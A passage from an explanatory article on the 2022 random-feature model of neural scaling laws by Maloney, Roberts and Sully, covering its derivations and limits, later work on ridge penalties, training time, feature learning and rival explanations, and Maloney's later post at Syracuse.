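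The trace $\mathrm{tr}\,\Omega$ is a sum of $N$ numbers, so the first and last terms grow as $T^2$ and $TN$. The middle term, whose diagram has crossing lines, grows only as $T$. The same pattern holds at every order. When $N$ and $T$ are both large, only the planar diagrams, which can be drawn without crossings, contribute significantly. Planar diagrams also contain smaller copies of the whole series, so the infinite sum can be replaced by a single equation with one unknown. In simulations, the error from leaving out the other diagrams was noticeable only when $N$ or $T$ was about ten or less.

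Parts of the result were already known. Louart, Liao and Couillet had averaged over random features with the data held fixed. Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Sharma had derived a power law from a similar model by assuming that the spectrum goes on forever. The new steps were to average over data and features together and to keep $M$ finite, which makes it possible to study where the power law stops.

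The calculation also revealed a symmetry between $N$ and $T$. The table of features is a product, $\varphi = ux$, of Gaussian random weights $u$ and Gaussian latent data $x$, and transposing it exchanges their roles. The regression solution can be rewritten to match, so the calculation for more features than examples is the same as for the opposite case, with $N$ and $T$ swapped. Intuitively, each example gives information about one more latent direction and each feature lets the learner represent one more, so a shortage of either limits the learner in the same way. The symmetry is exact only when the answers contain no random noise.

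### What they derived and what they fitted

The derived result is for a vanishing ridge penalty. Write $n$ for the smaller of $N$ and $T$, and $m$ for the larger. If both are below $M$ and the answers have no noise, the average test loss is

$$L = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2M}\,\frac{\Delta(n)}{1-n/m}, \qquad \text{where } \Delta \text{ solves } \sum_{I=1}^{M}\frac{\lambda_I}{\Delta+n\lambda_I}=1$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ sets the size of the weights in the correct answer. $\Delta(n)$ measures how much of the latent variation cannot be captured with only $n$ features or $n$ examples. This holds for any spectrum, not only a power law.

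For a power-law spectrum with $n$ far below $M$, $\Delta$ is close to $k\lambda_+/n^{\alpha}$, where $k$ depends only on $\alpha$. This is the scaling law. The eigenvalues fall as $I^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss as $n^{-\alpha}$, because what the learner misses is roughly the sum of the eigenvalues after the $n$th. The result also explains the plateau, where $m$ is much larger than $n$ and increasing it further changes almost nothing.

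But the formula becomes infinite when $N = T$. With equal numbers of features and examples, the learner can only just fit its training set, and doing so takes very large weights. The loss falls again past this point, a pattern known as double descent. A suitable ridge penalty removes the peak, which is absent from the 2020 formula.

Maloney and his coauthors could not calculate the loss at the best penalty. In his August talk Roberts listed this as an open problem, and the paper left it open. Instead they simulated the model, searched for the best $\gamma$ in each case, and found that the results fitted

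$$\frac{L_{\text{best}}}{L_0} \approx \left(N^{-1}+T^{-1}\right)^{\alpha} - M^{-\alpha}$$

When $M$ is very large, this is the 2020 formula with equal exponents. The constant $L_0$ comes from the calculation without a penalty, so the fit has no free parameters. For $\alpha = 1$, the expressions without a penalty and with the best one nearly agree when $N$ and $T$ are far apart. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $T = 100{,}000$, both give about $0.00101\,L_0$. With the same $N$ and $T = 2{,}000$, the result is $0.0020\,L_0$ without a penalty and $0.0015\,L_0$ with the best one.

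So the power law and the plateau are derived, but the shape of the curve between them is not. That matters because the practical advice is about the region where $N$ and $T$ are similar. Take $\alpha = 1$ and a very large $M$:

| Features $N$ | Examples $T$ | Loss divided by $L_0$ | Change from first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0015 | −25% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.0010 | −50% |
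| 1,000 | unlimited | 0.0010 | −50% |

Doubling both $N$ and $T$ is as good as having unlimited data for the original number of features, so it is best to increase them together, which agrees with the Chinchilla result. The gains for language models are much smaller because their exponents are well below one. At $\alpha = 0.1$, doubling both would cut the loss by only about 7%.

The paper also cites influential machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2021, across which the number of parameters grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of training examples. The authors took this as strong evidence that skilled practitioners had been following the policy without knowing it. The evidence seems weaker than that, since cheaper computing would have increased both numbers anyway.

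### Where the power law should end

The 2020 formula sets no limit on improvement as long as $N$ and $T$ both keep growing, but in the 2022 model $M$ is the limit.

If the learner has more than $M$ features, the extra ones are redundant, since all of them are combinations of the same $M$ latent features, and the loss depends only on $T$. The loss falls as $T^{-\alpha}$ at first, then much faster as $T$ approaches $M$, in proportion to $1 - T/M$. It reaches zero at $T = M$ because the correct answer depends on $M$ unknown weights, and $M$ examples without noise provide enough equations to solve for them. The same happens with $N$ and $T$ swapped. Simulations with $M = 1{,}000$ matched the prediction.

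If the answers contain random noise, the loss does not reach zero but falls as $1/T$ once $N$ and $T$ both exceed $M$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ below one, as in language models, the loss would fall faster than before. But the prediction assumes that the noise in different examples is unrelated, and the authors were not sure that this suits text prediction.

Nobody had seen either kind of change in a language model, which under the scaling-law model means that $M$ for language is larger than the sizes of the models and datasets of the time. Maloney and his coauthors suggested measuring $M$ by fitting their formula to larger models. Real text may have no definite $M$.

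A large $M$ can be consistent with the common view that natural data has few real degrees of freedom. A dataset can have thousands of latent features and a small intrinsic dimension, because a steep power law leaves most of the features with very little variation. One way to measure the intrinsic dimension $d$ is to see how quickly the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as the dataset size $T$ grows, since this distance falls as $T^{-1/d}$. In simulated data, $d$ was about $12/\alpha$ and did not depend on $M$.

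### A test that the model failed

The model starts from a large latent space, but a real network starts from a limited number of inputs and has to create extra features with nonlinear steps. The authors checked whether their synthetic data would still show a scaling law with limited inputs and nonlinear features.

Maloney and his coauthors generated data with 20,000 latent features and reduced each example to 784 inputs, each a random combination of those features. They then passed the inputs through a random ReLU layer with 20,000 features and fitted a regression. For comparison, they did the same with the sevens and nines from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image.

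The ReLU extended the power law in the spectrum for both kinds of data. But the test loss for the synthetic data stopped improving at about 784 examples, while the loss for the digits kept falling until the roughly 12,000 available images ran out.

The authors' explanation is that reducing 20,000 latent features to 784 inputs destroys information needed for the correct answer, and no later step can recover it. The pixels of a real image apparently contain nearly everything needed to identify the digit, and the nonlinear step makes more of that information usable. A longer power law in the spectrum can therefore produce a scaling law only if the new directions are relevant to the task, and the model does not predict when they are. It avoids the problem by giving the learner linear access to the latent space from the start.

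The model also cannot explain how loss depends on the amount of computation used for training, because ridge regression computes the best weights directly. It assumes the power law in the data, and Roberts listed the origin of that power law among the open questions in his talk.

The authors were most interested in adding features that change during training. They proposed using a method from Roberts and Yaida's book, which adds to the learner's prediction a small term containing products of pairs of parameters. This term would break the symmetry between $N$ and $T$, and they hoped it might produce unequal exponents like those measured in 2020.

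## Since 2022: work built on the model, and the post at Syracuse

Maloney, Roberts and Sully had fitted the loss at the best ridge penalty instead of deriving it, and their model did not include training time or features that change. By the end of 2024, other researchers had derived that loss and worked out versions of the model with training time or changing features. In newer work, from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly examine whether a power law in the data is the right explanation for neural scaling laws.

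### The loss with a ridge penalty

Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved the model for any value of the ridge parameter. Zhang, a physicist at the University of Utah, had presented the solution in January of that year at the Aspen Center for Physics, in a talk titled *Full solution to the neural scaling law model*. Like the 2022 authors he added up planar diagrams, but he arranged the sum so that the penalty could stay in it. When $M$ is very large, the loss at the best penalty is approximately

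$$\frac{L_{\text{best}}}{L_0} \approx \left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{T}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{1+\nu}{2}\right)^{1+\alpha}\frac{2+\alpha}{1+(1+\alpha)\nu}$$

$$\nu = \sqrt{1-\frac{4\omega NT}{(N+T)^2}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{(\alpha-1)(\alpha+2)}{\alpha(\alpha+1)}$$

The first factor is the formula that the 2022 authors had guessed from simulations. The rest is a correction, which equals one if $\alpha = 1$ or if $N$ and $T$ are far apart. When $N = T$, the loss is about 9% above the guess for $\alpha = 1/2$ and about 28% below it for $\alpha = 2$. The correction depends only on $\alpha$ and the ratio of $N$ to $T$, so if both grow in proportion, the loss still falls with exponent $\alpha$, and the advice to increase them together still holds. However, the result that doubling both is as good as having unlimited data is exact only for $\alpha = 1$.

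Zhang also found that the best penalty varies roughly as $(1/N+1/T)^{\alpha-1}$, so for $\alpha = 1/2$ it doubles when $N$ and $T$ both quadruple. If real networks follow a similar rule, engineers would not have to search for the best penalty again for each larger network. Too strong a penalty always raises the loss, but too weak a penalty does little harm unless $N$ and $T$ are close.

Without noise, the symmetry between features and examples turned out to hold for every value of the penalty. Swapping features and examples turns each planar diagram into itself or into another diagram in the sum.

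### Training time and computing budgets

In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan trained a similar model by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, and calculated the loss after $t$ steps. They described a task with two exponents. The eigenvalues of the data fall as $k^{-b}$, and the contribution of the $k$th latent feature to the answer falls as $k^{-a}$. In the 2022 model every latent feature has the same average weight, so $a = b = 1+\alpha$.

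Gradient descent takes about $1/\lambda$ steps to learn a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $t$ steps it has therefore learned roughly the first $t^{1/b}$ directions, and the contributions of the rest add up to a loss of

$$L \sim t^{-(a-1)/b}$$

If training continues for long enough, the size of the network or dataset limits how low the loss can go. The loss then falls as $N^{-(a-1)}$ or $T^{-(a-1)}$, unless $a$ is very large. In the 2022 model, the exponent is $\alpha$ for both features and examples, but only $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for training time.

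The amount of computation is proportional to $Nt$. Using it efficiently requires balancing the two sources of error, so $t$ must grow as $N^b$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 12.6 times as many steps. Since each step normally uses new data, this is close to the Chinchilla rule that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion.

The calculation also covers some other behaviors of real networks. Early in training, the extra loss from having a finite network falls as $1/N$ whatever the task; later, the exponent depends on the task. Reusing the same examples gradually creates a gap between training loss and test loss. Averaging the predictions of several small networks helps less than using the same computation on one larger network.

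In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked how large a model should be when data is unlimited but computation is limited. They credit the 2022 paper with formulating the setup, and two of them, Elliot and Courtney Paquette, worked at McGill. In one of their examples, computation is limited to ten million operations. A model with 1,600 parameters soon reaches the limit of what it can represent, while one with 51,200 runs out of operations before it has learned much. The best size is about 6,400 parameters.

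They then varied how quickly the eigenvalues fall and how quickly the answer's dependence on the latent features falls, and found four kinds of behaviour, or seven counting subdivisions. Depending on the two rates, performance can be limited by the capacity of the model, by random features that make some directions slow to train, or by noise from learning on small random batches. Over a large part of the range, the best number of parameters grows as the square root of the budget, whatever the exact rates, which agrees with Chinchilla. In a simulated case where the theory gives an exponent of 0.5, two ways of measuring it gave 0.508 and 0.525.

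The 2022 model itself lies outside that part of the range. Its optimal size grows as the budget to the power $1/(2+\alpha)$, which is close to square-root growth only when $\alpha$ is small.

### Features that change during training

Bordelon and his coauthors had noticed in their experiments that networks that learn their own features improve faster than the fixed-feature model predicts. They addressed this in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), using a two-layer linear network instead of the extra term proposed in the 2022 paper. The network's features also change by gradient descent, at an adjustable speed. Setting that speed to zero gives back the fixed-feature model.

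Tasks fall into three regimes depending on the number $\beta = (a-1)/b$, which is also the exponent for training time when the features are fixed. The table gives the exponent with which the loss falls as compute grows, if the compute is allocated optimally.

| Task | Condition | Fixed features | Changing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | $\beta < 1$ | $\dfrac{b\beta}{b+1}$ | $\dfrac{2b\beta}{b(1+\beta)+2}$ |
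| Easy | $1 < \beta < 2 - 1/b$ | $\dfrac{b\beta}{b\beta+1}$ | the same |
| Super-easy | $\beta > 2 - 1/b$ | $1 - \dfrac{1}{2b}$ | the same |

The exponent changes only for hard tasks, which would take infinitely large weights to fit exactly. As training pushes the weights up, the features grow too, and this keeps speeding up the learning of the remaining directions. The exponent for training time rises from $\beta$ to $2\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is nearly double when $\beta$ is small. In an easy task the weights settle at a finite size, so changes in the features can lower the loss by a constant factor but cannot make the curve steeper.

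In the 2022 model, the task is always hard because $\beta = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, learning features would raise the exponent for training time from about 0.09 to 0.17. The exponent for network size stays the same, so a network of a given size reaches its final loss sooner, but that loss is no lower. This is partly built into the setup, since the learned features can only be combinations of the $N$ features the network started with.

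Bordelon and colleagues tested the predictions on nonlinear networks. The new exponents worked well for artificial functions and an enlarged set of handwritten digits. On five million small colour images, the loss followed the prediction at first and then fell faster than predicted, so real networks probably gain something that the model lacks. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, which most modern models don't use.

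### Scaling laws from other sources

Theorists still cite the 2022 paper in work on new solvable models, as Enoch (2026) does in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. But several recent results count against the idea that scaling laws come from the spectrum of the data alone.

One is mathematical. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, showed that power-law data is neither sufficient nor necessary for a power law in the loss. If the eigenvalues follow an exact power law but the answer depends exponentially less on each successive direction, the error from what the model has not yet learned falls faster than any power of training time. Conversely, if the eigenvalues fall as $e^{-k}$ and the contributions to the answer as $e^{-\tau k}$, the error falls as a power law with exponent $\tau$. The error depends on how much of the answer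 lies in the directions that are slow to learn. This problem does not arise in the 2022 model, because it spreads the answer evenly over all the latent features.

Wang and colleagues also found that the learning rate and batch size can change the exponent or destroy the power law, so the exponent doesn't depend only on the model and its data. They checked part of this on a language model with 300 million parameters, where a curve fitted to training with one schedule predicted the loss with another.

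In experiments for *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) built a graph of 8,192 points joined at random by about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a random neighbour. These sequences contain no power law. Yet when they trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next step, the loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for the number of parameters and 0.75 for the amount of data. For data, an exponential fit had about 24 times the squared error of a power-law fit.

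This seems to rule out power-law data as a general requirement. It is weaker evidence about language, because some power laws arise just from averaging out noise. For example, if someone learned the graph by counting steps, the excess loss would fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data. The exponents for the graph are also higher than the data exponent of about 0.5 that the same team found when training on English.

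The 2020 formula, which the 2022 model was built to reproduce, has no constant for the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting this constant can make exponents look less than half their true size, and noted that other researchers had not adopted the formula. The 2022 model still explains why the loss has a power law and a plateau, but the exact curve it matches is no longer the standard one.

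*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposes a different mechanism. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere. In a simple model where every concept is represented this way, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the network's width for many distributions of concepts. Four families of open language models fit the prediction, with a measured exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the supporting measurements concern the output layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

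The most direct competitor predicts the exponent from text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, started from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated:

1. The correlation between tokens (words or pieces of words) that are $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-r}$.
2. In a training set of $T$ tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about $T^{-1/2}$. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance of about $T^{1/(2r)}$.
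3. The part of the uncertainty about the next token that more context can remove falls as $n^{-h}$ with the length $n$ of the context.
4. Putting these together, the reducible loss falls as $T^{-h/(2r)}$.

This matched the loss of two kinds of transformer on children's stories and on WikiText, the text collection used in the 2022 paper to measure a power-law spectrum. The theory has no parameters to fit to the scaling curve, but it is not quite a prediction from text alone, because the team had to train language models to estimate $h$. The argument also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for models with fixed features, such as the 2022 model.

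These theories still take some statistical pattern as given. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling from word frequencies but doesn't explain why the uncertainty in natural language follows a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the spectral account as "a mechanism, not a universal theorem for language models", which seems fair.

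### The missing measurement of M

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of $M$, the number of latent features, for language. The fit that Maloney and colleagues suggested is difficult because $M$ only subtracts a constant, $M^{-\alpha}$, in their formula, and real text adds another unknown constant, since nobody can predict the next word perfectly. A fit can determine only the difference between the two constants. Finding $M$ would probably require making $N$ and $T$ large enough for the curve to change shape.

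### How much the spectrum explains

The 2022 derivation may be correct and still explain too little. Its features are random, and the data affects the result only through the covariance spectrum. By this reasoning, meaningless data with the same covariance as language should produce much the same scaling curve, though a network trained on it would learn nothing like grammar or reasoning. A power law would then show that there is always more to learn without showing that any of it is useful. Language models' capabilities would have to come from structure that covariance does not capture.

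Much of this is right. Maloney and his coauthors set out in 2022 to explain test loss, not abilities, and their failed test with synthetic data showed that a suitable spectrum is not enough. The best reply is that the argument overstates the role of covariance. Two tasks with identical spectra can have very different loss curves, as the example with exponentially falling weights shows. In the theory of Cagnetta and his coauthors, the exponent for real text depends on how much a long context reveals about the next word, which correlations between pairs of words cannot determine. So a language model's scaling curve probably reflects some of the deeper structure of language, even if nobody can infer particular abilities from it.

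### Syracuse

In April 2025, the year after Maloney's move, Syracuse installed him as its first Kathy and Stan Walters Endowed Professor of Quantum Science, a post funded by a $2.5 million gift, according to Syracuse University's *Kathy and Stan Walters Endowed Professor of Quantum Science Installed*. He also directs the university's Institute for Quantum and Information Sciences.

The scaling-law paper looks like a temporary departure from Maloney's usual subjects. His later papers include *Resurgence, conformal blocks, and the sum over geometries in quantum gravity* (2023), *Liouville theory and the Weil-Petersson geometry of moduli space* (2024) and *A new observable for holographic cosmology* (2024), all on those older subjects. Syracuse University says he studies the connections between quantum information theory, field theory, statistical mechanics and quantum gravity.

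Quantum information theory studies how quantum systems store and process information. It applies to quantum computers and to black holes, whose entropy measures how much information they can hold. In Syracuse University's *Quantum Information Science*, a conversation with his colleague Simon Catterall, Maloney said that one of the most exciting ideas in the group's theoretical work is to understand systems "ranging from quantum materials to black holes" by their ability to process and encode information. The group's experimentalists work on superconducting devices.

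When asked for the biggest recent breakthrough, Maloney chose the experiments that have given quantum computers surprisingly small error rates. He said that progress on several kinds of hardware had turned a "pie in the sky" dream into a field of scientific and social importance. Catterall made the forecasts about what quantum computers will do over the next 25 years, and neither he nor Maloney discussed AI.
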